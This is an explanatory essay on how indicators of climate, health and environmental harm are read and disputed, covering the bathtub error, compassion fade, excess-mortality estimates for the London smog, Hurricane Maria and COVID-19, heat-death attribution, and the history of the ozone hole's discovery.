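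In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, on Springer Nature Communities, the researchers accept that emotional connection could also play a role, as could the smaller mental effort of reading a yes-or-no graph. In all three experiments the yes-or-no graph showed ice and the continuous graph showed temperature, so the results cannot show whether the format or the consequence matters more. Separating them would require an experiment that varies each independently. One group could see the number of days of ice each winter, which shows the loss as a continuous quantity, and another could see whether each winter was warmer than a fixed temperature.

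If the format matters most, cause-showing indicators could use it too. Rachit Dubey, the senior author, suggests in Technology Networks' *People Better Understand Climate Change When Shown Stark, Binary Data* that this is why "climate stripes" are so compelling. These are rows of coloured bars, one for each year, that turn from mostly blue to mostly red and show only temperature. NASA does something similar when it draws the edge of the ozone hole at 220 Dobson units. But viewers may see a sudden change where the data show only a gradual one. Benedick made much the same mistake when he said that the ozone layer had suffered no damage until it suddenly collapsed.

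### The bathtub error

Even people who know that carbon dioxide is harmful often misjudge what it would take to stop its curve from rising. Carbon dioxide in the air is a stock, meaning an amount that builds up over time. Emissions add to it, and plants and oceans remove some of it.

A bathtub works the same way. Suppose the tap delivers 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 5, so the bath gains 5 litres a minute. If someone who has been opening the tap wider and wider now leaves it where it is, the bath still gains 5 litres a minute. The water stops rising only when the tap is down to 5 litres a minute, and falls only when the tap delivers less than that:

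change in the stock = inflow − outflow

In *Cloudy skies*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2002) reported that human emissions were about twice the rate of removal. They calculated that emissions would have to fall by more than half just to hold the concentration steady, because the oceans and plants would absorb less as they filled up. Many people believe instead that the concentration levels off as soon as emissions stop rising. Some also expect the temperature to drop as soon as emissions do.

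Sterman and Booth Sweeney had first found the error in an earlier experiment. They showed students a picture of a bathtub and a graph of water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch the amount of water in the tub. Many drew impossible answers, although the task needed almost no calculation. The researchers then gave climate versions to students at MIT, Harvard and the University of Chicago, most of them studying for business degrees. These students also did poorly, even though two-thirds of the MIT group had a first degree in engineering, computing, mathematics or science. None received money or a grade for the task, so some may not have tried very hard.

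In a later version, reported in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave 212 MIT graduate students a description of how carbon dioxide accumulates, taken from a United Nations summary. The students then saw a scenario in which the concentration rises to 400 parts per million and levels off by 2100, and had to draw the future removal of carbon dioxide and the emissions that would produce this result. Of the 212, 84% drew curves that could not produce it, and nearly two-thirds kept emissions above removal throughout. A typical student drew emissions that rose and levelled off as the concentration did, a shortcut that psychologists call pattern matching.

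Haste explains only some of the errors. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018) gave 141 staff and students at the University of Western Australia an easier version of the task, with four graphs to choose from. They chose correctly 44% of the time, which is at the top of the 6–44% range in earlier studies. When they explained their choices, 21% used pattern matching, but 28% compared emissions with removal and got the relationship wrong.

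Discussion helped more than thinking alone. After ten minutes in an online chat, 75% of four-person groups chose the correct graph, compared with 38% of people who spent that time alone. Some groups may have adopted the answer of the one member who knew it, but members also improved when answering individually, from 41% correct before the discussion to 61% afterwards.

Analogies have had mixed success. Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017), in *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, report that comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub reduces the error in some studies, depending on people's education and on whether they also see graphs of the flows. In their own experiment, participants tried to double the size of a simulated economy by setting yearly growth targets. Growth produced emissions, and the resulting warming later held growth back. Participants who learned about these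 links at the start came closer to the best strategy and avoided dangerous warming, and their advantage lasted more than 200 decisions.

People can make the bathtub error about harm-showing numbers too. *Interpreting time-series COVID data* treats active cases as a stock that new infections increase and recoveries and deaths reduce. Active cases can therefore keep rising after new infections start to fall. People who misjudge where a case count is heading still know that it counts sick people, whereas the same mistake about carbon dioxide may lead them to conclude that holding emissions steady is enough.

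### Supplying the missing steps

If people misread a cause-showing number because they don't know how the cause leads to the damage, an explanation of the steps may help. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark tested a short explanation of how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Sunlight reaches the ground mostly as visible light, and the Earth sends the energy back out as infrared. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared, which slows the energy's escape. When people add more of these gases, the energy escapes even more slowly, and the Earth warms.

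In the first survey, of 270 people in San Diego parks and at a community college, 80% accepted that the world was warming, but hardly anyone knew how greenhouse gases cause it. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and nobody correctly described the difference between incoming visible light and outgoing infrared. Asked about possible causes, 74% wrongly named ozone depletion as a major one. Many had apparently heard of damage to the ozone layer and used it to explain warming. Those who knew more about the mechanism were somewhat more likely to accept that warming was happening, but the correlation was only 0.22.

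To test whether knowledge changes belief, Ranney and Clark gave people a 400-word version of the explanation, which took less than two minutes to read. They tried it first on 126 students at two American universities. The share who correctly explained how incoming and outgoing energy differ rose from 20% to 56%. Acceptance of global warming also rose, on average by 14% of the gap between people's starting answers and the top of the scale.

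Later experiments tested whether the change would last. Among 80 Berkeley students, average acceptance on a scale from 1 to 9 rose from 6.20 to 6.54, and was still 6.44 about four days later. Among 38 people recruited online, it rose from 6.3 to 6.6, and stayed there among the 28 who returned after five or six days. In a longer test, 63 high-school students had 45 minutes of teaching over a week. Some also learned six striking climate statistics, and others learned six unrelated to climate. After 34 days, those who had learned the climate statistics had kept about twice as much of their new knowledge of the mechanism as the others.

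These gains are small, and most were measured by comparing the same people before and after reading. Participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. Ranney and Clark checked for this with groups that skipped the first questionnaire, and concluded that such guessing did not explain the results.

They also dispute the view that political loyalty makes such explanations useless or counterproductive. In the online experiment, the correlation between conservatism and the gain in acceptance was −0.03, and five of the eight most conservative participants became more accepting. But the experiment had only 38 participants, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.29. The result is evidence against a strong backlash among conservatives but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

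Numbers alone can shift opinion in either direction. Another 38 online participants guessed each of seven representative climate statistics before seeing the correct figure, and this raised their acceptance of global warming from 6.4 to 6.8. When Ranney and Clark instead gave 104 students misleading statistics, acceptance fell and the students became much less confident in their knowledge. Campaigners use statistics of this kind to cast doubt on warming, such as the slight cooling of the Earth between 1940 and 1975. People who don't know the causal steps behind warming have little to check such a number against.

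Together, the experiments suggest that a cause-showing number can persuade people once they understand what it leads to. The evidence is indirect, because Ranney and Clark measured belief in global warming and not how people judge a carbon dioxide graph. Their text also explains only why temperatures rise, so readers still have to work out how warming leads to failed crops or deaths. The explanation of the ozone layer is much shorter, which some writers attribute to its better metaphor.

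### Many victims, little extra feeling

A death count needs no such explanation, but people may not feel ten times as much about ten deaths as about one. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, has argued that feeling can even weaken as the number of victims grows. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, tested this by asking Swedish students to give money to poor children whose names and photographs they had seen. Where the researchers set a limit, a student could give at most about 70 kronor to one child or group. The table shows the average amounts given.

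| Type of donation | Students | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 208 | 37.7 | 26.3 | Not tested |
| Real | 168 | 24.5 | 21.5 | Not tested |
| Real, from one randomly chosen answer | 107 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Hypothetical, unrelated children | 131 in both rows | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Hypothetical, children described as a family | | Not tested | 32.9 | 32.1 |

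Giving fell as the number of children rose, but the effect was much weaker with real money. The test statistics imply a drop of about 0.86 standard deviations between one child and two when the donations were hypothetical, and about 0.26 when they were real. The real-money result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. In the experiment with 107 students, activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling was strongest when the students saw one child. Västfjäll and colleagues take this as a sign of warm feeling.

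The decline disappeared when the researchers showed the children in a single photograph and called them a family. People may care more easily about a group they can picture as one thing. This part of the evidence is thin because the 131 students were split across five conditions.

Västfjäll and colleagues also tested responses to possible deaths by asking 559 University of Oregon students to choose between two plans for dealing with a train leaking chemicals. One plan had an equal chance of 40 or 60 deaths. The other had an equal chance of 150 deaths or none, and about half the students chose it, although on average it would kill 25 more people. When the researchers replaced "none" with the death of one named engineer, shown in a photograph, 34% chose that plan, even though the average number of deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5. With three named engineers, 40% chose it. Going from zero deaths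 to one changed the students' choices much more than going from one to three.

Larger experiments have cast doubt on the claim that compassion declines as the number of victims rises. In an earlier experiment with 120 people, participants felt less compassion for eight children than for one, but only when they expected a request for money. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), including Slovic and Västfjäll, showed 1,177 Americans either one child or eight children from Darfur. These participants felt more compassion for the eight, whether or not they expected a request. The number of children explained about 2% of the variation in compassion and had no reliable effect on how much people said they would give.

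A related claim, that people give more to an identified person than to anonymous victims, has also held up poorly. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,003 Americans to repeat a well-known 2005 experiment. They found no evidence that people would give more to an identified child than to an unidentified one, according to the entry on *The "identified victim" effect* in FORRT's atlas of replications. The atlas's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* lists a failed replication of a 2007 experiment by Slovic and two colleagues, with an estimated effect of zero. Feldman, a co-author of both replications, notes in a peer review that a 2016 analysis of 41 results found a weak average correlation of 0.05, which fell to 0.002 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

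The wider evidence on whether larger groups of victims receive less help is mixed. *Helping one or helping many?*, which pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that they do. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found the same decline for environmental victims, but only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists. In *Compassion for all*, however, Meier found that appeals for larger groups raised more money on the fundraising site GoFundMe. Visitors to the site can compare several appeals at once, whereas most laboratory participants see only one.

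It is therefore doubtful that people generally care less as a death toll rises. There is better evidence that their concern grows far more slowly than the number of victims. Even in the experiment by Hagman and colleagues, eight children evoked only slightly more compassion than one. People can see from a harm count that something is wrong and still have little sense of whether it has become ten times worse.

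### Deaths or recoveries

The same outbreak can also look more or less alarming depending on which outcome people count. Vacondio, Priolo and colleagues (2021), in *Worry, Perceived Threat and Media Communication as Predictors of Self-Protective Behaviors*, tested this in Italy, Austria and the United Kingdom from 11 to 18 April 2020, when all three countries were in lockdown. Each of the 547 students in the final sample read a short text about either the coronavirus or seasonal flu. Every text gave the total number of infections and either the number of deaths or the number of recoveries.

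Students who read about deaths worried more than those who read about recoveries, but this difference explained only about 1.6% of the variation in worry (a partial eta squared of 0.016). Which figure they read had no detectable direct effect on how threatening they judged the disease to be or on how often they said they took precautions such as washing their hands. Vacondio and colleagues did find a small indirect effect, in which reading about deaths raised worry and worry raised the perceived threat. The lockdowns may have left little room for behaviour to differ. The worry score also combined worry about the disease with worry about government policy and media coverage.

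The disease the students read about mattered far more, explaining about 42% of the variation in worry. Those who read about the coronavirus also reported taking more precautions. By April 2020 they had already heard a lot about the virus, so one more figure, even a death count, could add little.

### From ratings to policy

An indicator has a political effect only if it changes what people support or do, and few of these experiments measured either. Xie and colleagues asked participants whether governments should act on climate change now or go slowly. Those who had solved the carbon dioxide problem were not reliably more likely to favour acting now. This was a weak test of whether the bathtub error makes people complacent, because 69% already favoured acting now before they began and nobody wanted to wait and see. Support for acting now rose to 81% by the end of the session, and it rose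 both among people who had worked alone and among those who had discussed the problem.

Describing large numbers of victims may build support for a policy at least as well as describing one. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) showed 924 Americans charity appeals about one poor single mother, five, millions, or one alongside the millions. The number made no significant difference to people's feelings, willingness to donate or support for government aid. A second experiment, with 1,085 people, also found no difference between an individual and a large group. Hart and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Americans supported welfare more strongly after seeing statistics on poverty than after reading about one poor person, and another in which people supported climate policy more after reading about many threatened polar bears than about one. A story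 about one person can lead readers to blame that person for the problem, which a statistic is less likely to do.

None of the experiments measured votes or changes in the law, and none followed people long enough to show lasting concern. Liu and colleagues leave for future research the question of whether their lake graphs would lead anyone to act. The longest follow-up was 34 days, in Ranney and Clark's classroom experiment with 59 students.

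## How death counts are attributed and disputed

Participants in those experiments accepted the death counts they read. In practice, someone has to decide which deaths to include, and that decision can change a toll by a factor of ten or more. The decision depends on attribution, the finding that a particular cause produced a particular harm.

### Certificates and time windows

A doctor who certifies a death writes down the illnesses or injuries that led to it, and a statistics office selects one of them as the underlying cause. Certificates describe what went wrong in the body much better than what triggered it. If a man with a weak heart dies during a heat wave, his certificate will probably list his heart condition without mentioning the heat.

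Statisticians have known since at least the influenza epidemic of 1889–90 that death certificates can undercount influenza deaths. Doctors in Paris certified only 213 influenza deaths that December and January, according to *Indirect Mortality from Influenza* (1890), although the city had 5,500 more deaths than average. Jacques Bertillon, who ran the city's statistics department, thought that many victims had seen a doctor only once they had pneumonia or bronchitis. Influenza had also hastened the deaths of people with heart disease, diabetes or tuberculosis. The undercount continues. Walkowiak and Walkowiak (2023), in *From respiratory diseases to nervous system disorders*, estimate that Poland had 142,000 influenza-associated deaths between 2000 and 2019, and that official records list 0.61% of them as influenza.

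In an epidemic, officials can count every death within a fixed time of a positive test, which avoids relying on each doctor's judgement. England adopted a limit of 28 days in August 2020. Such a rule includes someone who dies in a car crash a week after testing positive, but misses people who die of the disease after five weeks in intensive care or without ever being tested. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that doctors have no universally agreed rule for when an infected person's death counts as a COVID-19 death, and that political considerations appear to have prevented accurate reporting in some places.

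### Observed minus expected deaths

Excess mortality removes the need to judge individual deaths. A statistician counts everyone who died in a period, whatever the cause, and subtracts the number who would have died in normal conditions:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

Nobody can observe the expected number, or baseline, so the statistician has to estimate it from earlier years. Suppose a town with an ageing population had 1,000, 1,020, 1,040, 1,060 and 1,080 deaths in the five years before an epidemic, and 1,200 in the epidemic year. The toll depends on the baseline:

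| Baseline | Expected deaths | Excess deaths | Excess as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five years | 1,040 | 160 | 15.4% |
| The year before | 1,080 | 120 | 11.1% |
| Continuation of the trend | 1,100 | 100 | 9.1% |

The trend is the best baseline here because deaths had been rising by 20 a year. An official who used the average instead would report 60% more epidemic deaths from the same records.

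Real estimates can change this much. The World Health Organization (WHO) first put Germany's excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 at 195,000, according to *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022). The researchers suspected that the German records for 2016–2018 were incomplete and scaled them up, which made 2019 look like a dip. They then fitted a flexible curve, which followed the dip downwards and made the expected deaths too low. With unadjusted data and a straight line, the estimate fell to 122,000.

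Excess mortality is sensitive to such choices because it is usually a small difference between two large numbers. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that global deaths in 2020 were 8% above the expected level, so a 1% error in expected deaths would change the excess by about an eighth.

### The London smog

In December 1952 a four-day fog trapped coal smoke over London. Logan, chief medical statistician at the General Register Office, which compiled the country's death records, put the toll at about 4,000 in *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*. Death records listed the extra deaths under ordinary diseases. In the week ending 13 December, deaths from bronchitis were ten times their average for the previous three weeks, deaths from influenza seven times and deaths from pneumonia five times, according to a health officer's report in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*. In *The Big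 Smoke*, the record of a witness seminar, Roy Parker, then a student in London, recalled that officials needed time to collect the death returns and analyse them without computers.

Deaths stayed high after the fog lifted. Between 21 December and the end of February, Greater London had 8,275 more deaths than in the same weeks a year earlier. The Ministry of Health suggested influenza as the cause, and its estimates of deaths from the smog included only those up to 20 December.

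Influenza could have caused only a small part of this excess. In one Greater London general practice, 6% of patients caught influenza that winter, and over two decades about 0.2% of its influenza patients died. At those rates, influenza would have killed about 1,000 of Greater London's roughly 8.6 million people. To account for the full excess, it would have had to infect four times as many people and kill twice as large a share of them.

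Adding the later excess deaths to the original 4,000 gives a toll of about 12,000, or about 11,000 without the likely influenza deaths. Both figures use a single earlier winter as the baseline, and they may be somewhat too high because that winter had no influenza epidemic.

In 1956, decades before anyone had worked out the higher toll, Parliament passed the Clean Air Act, which allowed local councils to restrict smoke from coal fires. The lower toll evidently did not prevent the law from passing. The deaths were also easier to link to their cause than those in most harm counts, because Londoners could see and smell the smoke, they knew that much of it came from their own fireplaces, and the first deaths came within days.

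### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, a US territory, on 20 September 2017. The official death toll stood at 64 until August 2018. According to George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, the toll was so low mainly because it included only direct deaths, such as drownings and deaths from collapsing buildings. It would not have included a patient who died because a power cut stopped a breathing machine.

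Staff at the death registry, who normally handled about 75 deaths a day, noticed that the number had risen well above that, but very few of the certificates they checked mentioned the hurricane. Most doctors had no formal training in filling in death certificates. Some told the university's researchers that they were reluctant to link a death to a hurricane because the judgement was subjective or they feared legal liability.

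Puerto Rico's governor commissioned the university to produce an independent estimate. Its researchers found that 16,608 people had died from September 2017 to February 2018, compared with an expected 13,633. The difference is 2,975, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

The baseline had to account for people leaving the island, because the population fell by about 8% over those months and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. If everyone who left had gone at once and had been typical of the population, a baseline that ignored their departure would have been nearly 1,200 deaths too high and would have hidden about 40% of the excess. The real effect was probably smaller, because people left gradually.

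Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018) reports that the government adopted the new figure. About two weeks later, President Donald Trump denied that 3,000 people had died and claimed that the count included people who had died of old age. He was wrong about the method, because the researchers subtract expected deaths, which include people who would have died of old age anyway. The university replied the same day, in its *Statement Issued by Milken Institute School of Public Health* (2018), that 2,975 was "the most accurate and unbiased estimate of excess mortality to date".

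An excess count is still easier to deny than a list of names, since nobody can say which of the 16,608 people who died were among the 2,975 excess deaths. Rival estimates add to the doubt. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* cites a Harvard survey that put the toll as high as 4,645. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* describes a later review of the estimates, which concluded that 3,000 to 3,500 people may have died. The lowest of these figures, 2,975, is more than 40 times the original toll.

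To fix what had gone wrong, the university recommended better emergency planning, training for doctors and legal protection for those who certify deaths in a disaster. In the Associated Press' *Hurricane's death toll in Puerto Rico put at nearly 3,000* (2018), Lynn Goldman, the dean of the university's public health school, doubted that the island could afford any of it. Puerto Rico was then trying to restructure part of its public debt of more than $70 billion.

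### Reported and excess deaths from COVID-19

Governments reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to the WHO for 2020 and 2021. For the same two years, Msemburi and colleagues estimate 14.83 million excess deaths, with a range of 13.23 to 16.58 million. The excess includes people who died of COVID-19 without being tested, and people who died of something else because they could not get medical care. It is a net figure, so mild influenza seasons and fewer deaths from other causes lower it, and in France it was smaller than the number of reported COVID-19 deaths.

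Msemburi and colleagues cite countries where the virus spread little, such as Australia and New Zealand, in response to the possible objection that lockdowns caused many of the excess deaths. Both countries had restrictions but few excess deaths, which suggests that COVID-19 directly caused most of the excess in many countries.

The estimates are weakest where governments keep poor records. Only 100 countries had monthly national death figures for the pandemic, including 6 of the 47 in the WHO's Africa region. For India, the researchers had data from 17 of 36 states and territories. They estimated 4.74 million excess deaths (range 3.31 to 6.45 million), roughly ten times the official count. India's government publicly objected to the use of modelling. A country can dispute its toll more easily when it registers deaths poorly, because outsiders have to fill the gaps with a model.

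### Whether deaths or cases prompted action

During the pandemic most governments published both cases and deaths, so researchers could compare how people reacted to an earlier indicator (cases) and a later one (deaths). *Drivers of COVID-19 policy stringency in 175 countries and territories* (Jalloh, Zeebari et al., 2022) used an index that scores the strictness of government rules from 0 to 100. From March to August 2020, one additional weekly death per 100,000 people was associated with a rise of 2.1 points within a week, and one additional case with a rise of 0.11. A year later the figures were 0.7 and 0.02.

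Jalloh and colleagues conclude that governments' rules were more strongly associated with deaths than with cases. But by the end of 2021, countries had reported about 53 cases for every death. At that ratio, the cases accompanying one death in the first period would be associated with a rise of 5.8 points, compared with 2.1 for the death itself. This conversion is rough because the ratio varied between countries and over time, but it removes most of the apparent advantage of deaths. The regional results also vary too widely to support much, ranging in the first period from a rise of 97 points per death in the Western Pacific to a fall of 9 in the Eastern Mediterranean.

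Besley and Dray (2022), in *Pandemic responsiveness*, avoided the problem of units by comparing proportional changes. They used location data from about 20 million American smartphones to score how much people in each county stayed at home and avoided others. The table shows how many percentage points of extra distancing their coefficients imply for a doubling of each count.

| Count that doubles | Deaths | Cases |
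|---|---|---|
| New in the past week, no lockdown | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| New in the past week, during a lockdown | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Running total, whole period | 1.8 | 2.7 |

People reacted more to new deaths than to new cases, but more to total cases than to total deaths. Besley and Dray's summary gives deaths a much larger lead over cases, with a coefficient of 11 against 3. These two figures are probably not comparable, because the regression behind the 11 explains only 36% of the variation in distancing, while the others in the same set explain about 88%.

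Other studies also found that deaths affected behaviour, but not that they always mattered more than cases. *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) found that consumer traffic in the United States fell by 60 percentage points, that legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points, and that the number of deaths reported in a county strongly influenced traffic there. A follow-up described by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute found that recent deaths drove behaviour in the summer and the cumulative toll mattered more later. In the Netherlands, *The impact of policy restrictions and mobility changes on excess mortality* found that visits to workplaces and to retail and leisure venues followed deaths more closely, while grocery shopping and public transport use followed cases more closely.

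All these findings are correlations, which several things could distort. Case counts depend on how many people get tested, which is why *Trust in Government Actions During the COVID-19 Crisis* compares countries by deaths. Early in 2020, when tests were scarce, people may have tracked deaths simply because the case figures were poor. Distancing also reduces later cases and deaths, so people's reaction to both may look weaker than it was. Because deaths come weeks after infections, a government that acted on rising cases might bring in its rules just as deaths began to climb, and so seem to be reacting to deaths.

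Norway, Denmark and Finland imposed strict rules before they had many cases or deaths, according to *A comparison of COVID-19 epidemiological indicators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, and Finland*.

Some experimental evidence suggests that death figures affect people's intentions. Gutierrez, Rubli and Tavares (2020), in *Information and behavioral responses during a pandemic*, randomly assigned people in Mexico to see death figures that either did or did not allow for reporting delays. Those who saw the uncorrected figures thought the risk of infection was lower and were less willing to keep their distance from others. The experiment did not test case counts, so it cannot show whether death counts or case counts have more influence.

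### Disputing the link from either end

In London and Puerto Rico, officials and politicians accepted that people had died but disputed what had killed them. Companies can do the same over deaths linked to chatbots. A death is obviously a harm, but most deaths have several causes, so anyone who wants to avoid blame can point to a different one.

When an indicator measures a driver, the dispute is usually over how much damage the driver will do. Scientists could measure CFCs in the air well, but governments that wanted to delay could still question how much ozone the chemicals would destroy. In both kinds of dispute, the weak point is the causal link between the driver and the damage, and measuring either one more accurately does little to strengthen it.

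Evidence about the link has to come from elsewhere, such as the timing of deaths. In London, deaths tracked the daily level of pollution during the smog. Weekly deaths also tracked pollution through that winter, even when researchers left out the week of the smog.

### Heat deaths and climate change

Scientists who attribute heat deaths to climate change have to show two things that can be disputed, that heat killed people whose death certificates mostly name other causes and that human emissions caused the heat. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* (Barnes, Masselot and colleagues, 2026) does this for 854 cities and the summers of 2000 to 2025 by comparing the real climate with an imagined one without human-induced climate change.

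For each city, they use weather records and climate models to estimate how much human activity has warmed the summer. They subtract that warming from the actual daily temperatures, which gives a second set of temperatures for a world without it. They then apply curves that relate temperature to the risk of death in each age group, based on deaths between 2000 and 2019, to both sets:

deaths due to warming = heat deaths at actual temperatures − heat deaths at temperatures without warming

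In October 2026, the team's *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe in summer 2026* used the method to estimate 50,391 heat deaths from June to August. It estimated that 32,619 of these, or 65% (95% interval 53% to 73%), would not have happened without human-caused warming. For the summer of 2025, the method gave an estimate of 24,572 heat deaths, with 68% due to warming, up from 39% in 2000.

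These figures are modelled estimates, not counts of individual deaths. The curves assume that people are as vulnerable to heat as they were before 2020. Since then, air conditioning and heat warnings may have reduced that vulnerability, and ageing may have increased it. The calculation also leaves out humidity and hot nights, which could make the estimates too low.

Official counts are a partial check on these estimates. France reported 5,764 excess deaths between 17 June and 2 July 2026, and Germany estimated about 16,000 heat deaths from April to early September. Barnes and colleagues find such figures broadly consistent with their own after allowing for people outside the 854 cities. But many official estimates compare deaths with a baseline from recent years, which may already include some warming. If hot summers become normal, more heat deaths will count as expected, and the official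 excess could shrink even if heat kills just as many people.

The share of deaths due to warming also tends to be lower in the worst heat waves. It dropped to 57% between 17 June and 1 July 2026, when almost a third of the summer's heat deaths occurred, because a heat wave that severe would have been dangerous even without warming. The share was highest, at about 80%, in Estonia, Bulgaria and Finland, where the summer was fairly cool and few people died of heat. Climate change therefore often accounts for a smaller share of the deaths in the heat waves that get the most attention.

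Estimates can also differ because studies measure different things. An earlier study of the 2003 heat wave attributed about 70% of heat deaths in central Paris and 20% in London to climate change. Barnes and colleagues put the shares for that summer at 30% in Paris and 36% in London. The earlier study counted only deaths on days above a temperature threshold and estimated how much more likely warming had made a toll that high. Barnes and colleagues include moderately warm days and estimate how many fewer people would have died without warming. Someone who wants to dismiss both results can still point to the disagreement.

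*Attributing heatwave mortality to human-induced climate change in Greece* argues that such figures can strengthen support for climate policy, because people who connect extreme weather with climate change are more likely to favour action. This correlation in public opinion does not show that a government would cut emissions faster after learning that warming had caused 32,619 deaths.

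## What the ozone hole did to the ozone negotiations

The ozone hole is the usual example of a harm-showing indicator that changed what governments did. In the common version of the story, scientists discovered the hole in 1985, the public became alarmed, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from a Canadian think tank, follows this version closely. It credits the discovery with spurring governments to act, and lists an American ban on CFCs in spray cans among the measures countries took afterwards.

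The American ban came about seven years before the discovery of the hole. With events in the right order, the hole had a smaller part in the 1987 treaty than people commonly think, and a larger part in what governments did over the next three years.

### Eleven years of politics before the hole

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets. They worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could set off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone for decades, but the stratosphere seemed to contain very little chlorine. The following year, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a source. CFCs do not break down or wash out with rain in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until strong sunlight splits them and releases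 their chlorine.

The United States acted on the theory alone. In 1977 Congress authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that could reasonably be expected to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so, as Benedick points out, the agency did not have to prove damage. A partial ban on CFCs in spray cans followed. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann 2018) dates it to 1977, while a newspaper headline cited in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) dates it to 1978. Spray cans were an easy place to start because roll-on deodorants, pump sprays and cans that used butane already existed, and consumers were happy to buy them. Grundmann, a sociologist, draws here on Edward Parson's history of ozone protection.

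International work had also begun. By IISD's own dates, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a plan for ozone research in 1977, and governments decided in 1981 to draft a convention. The Vienna Convention, which they signed in March 1985, committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published the measurements that revealed the hole.

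| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish the theory that CFCs destroy ozone |
| 1977–78 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention, without limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the loss of ozone over Antarctica |
| November 1985 | *The New York Times* prints a satellite image of the hole |
| September 1986 | The American CFC industry accepts international controls |
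| December 1986 | Formal negotiations on limits begin |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which limits eight chemicals |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere |
| June 1990 | Ninety-three countries agree to ban the main ozone-depleting chemicals |

The hole cannot explain anything in the first three rows. At most, it can explain why governments moved in 30 months from a convention without limits to a treaty that set limits.

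### Why the satellites did not raise the alarm

The British team used an old-fashioned ground-based instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, which measures how much ultraviolet light gets through the atmosphere. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, one of Shanklin's first tasks at the survey was checking the instrument's paper records. Benedick, who wrongly describes the measurements as coming from balloons, says spring ozone had fallen about 40% below its 1960s level. Douglass and colleagues put the drop at about 30%.

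A NASA satellite had measured ozone worldwide since 1978, and by October 1983 its data clearly showed the hole. Benedick told the Senate that nobody noticed because the satellite computers rejected any measurement too far below what the models predicted. The same story appears in teaching material such as the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two NASA scientists who worked on the data, call the story misinformation in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*.

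By their account, the software flagged the low readings and people noticed the flags. The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. Calculating ozone from that light is mathematically unstable, so the software relied on 21 standard profiles of the amount of ozone at each height. Scientists had built these profiles from earlier measurements, with total ozone ranging from 200 to 650 Dobson units. The software marked readings far outside that range as suspect because it could not process them reliably.

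Slow computers and the lack of a digital data link had put the processing about nine months behind, so the team reached the October 1983 measurements only in June 1984, or in August according to RealClimate (2017), a blog run by climate scientists. The flags accumulated over Antarctica, and the team found the problem within hours. They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life, but soon ruled it out. They then looked for a ground measurement to compare.

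The American station at the South Pole had reported a normal amount of ozone for the season, about twice what the satellite measured. The station's figures were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, and scientists later retracted them. But in 1984 the NASA team trusted the station, which had been a reliable check before. They waited until October, when new readings from the South Pole agreed with the satellite. In December they submitted a summary for a conference the following August, and the British paper came out in between.

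The British readings from Halley Bay might have settled the matter months earlier, but the station did not send its data to the international archive that the NASA team was using. Shanklin had in fact written to NASA in October 1983 to report values of around 200 units and ask whether satellites could confirm them. His letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data, and nobody had processed the relevant measurements yet anyway. Nor was a value of 200 alarming in itself. An earlier satellite had occasionally reported values that low since 1970, although nobody knew whether they were real. (NASA's present statement that nothing before 1979 fell below 220 units implies that they were not.)

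Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own work, and RealClimate relies on statements from the same two scientists, so it is not independent support. But others can check parts of their account, such as the retraction published in a journal in 1986. Benedick cites no source for his account. He was also wrong about where the limits came from, because the standard profiles were based on past measurements, not predictions.

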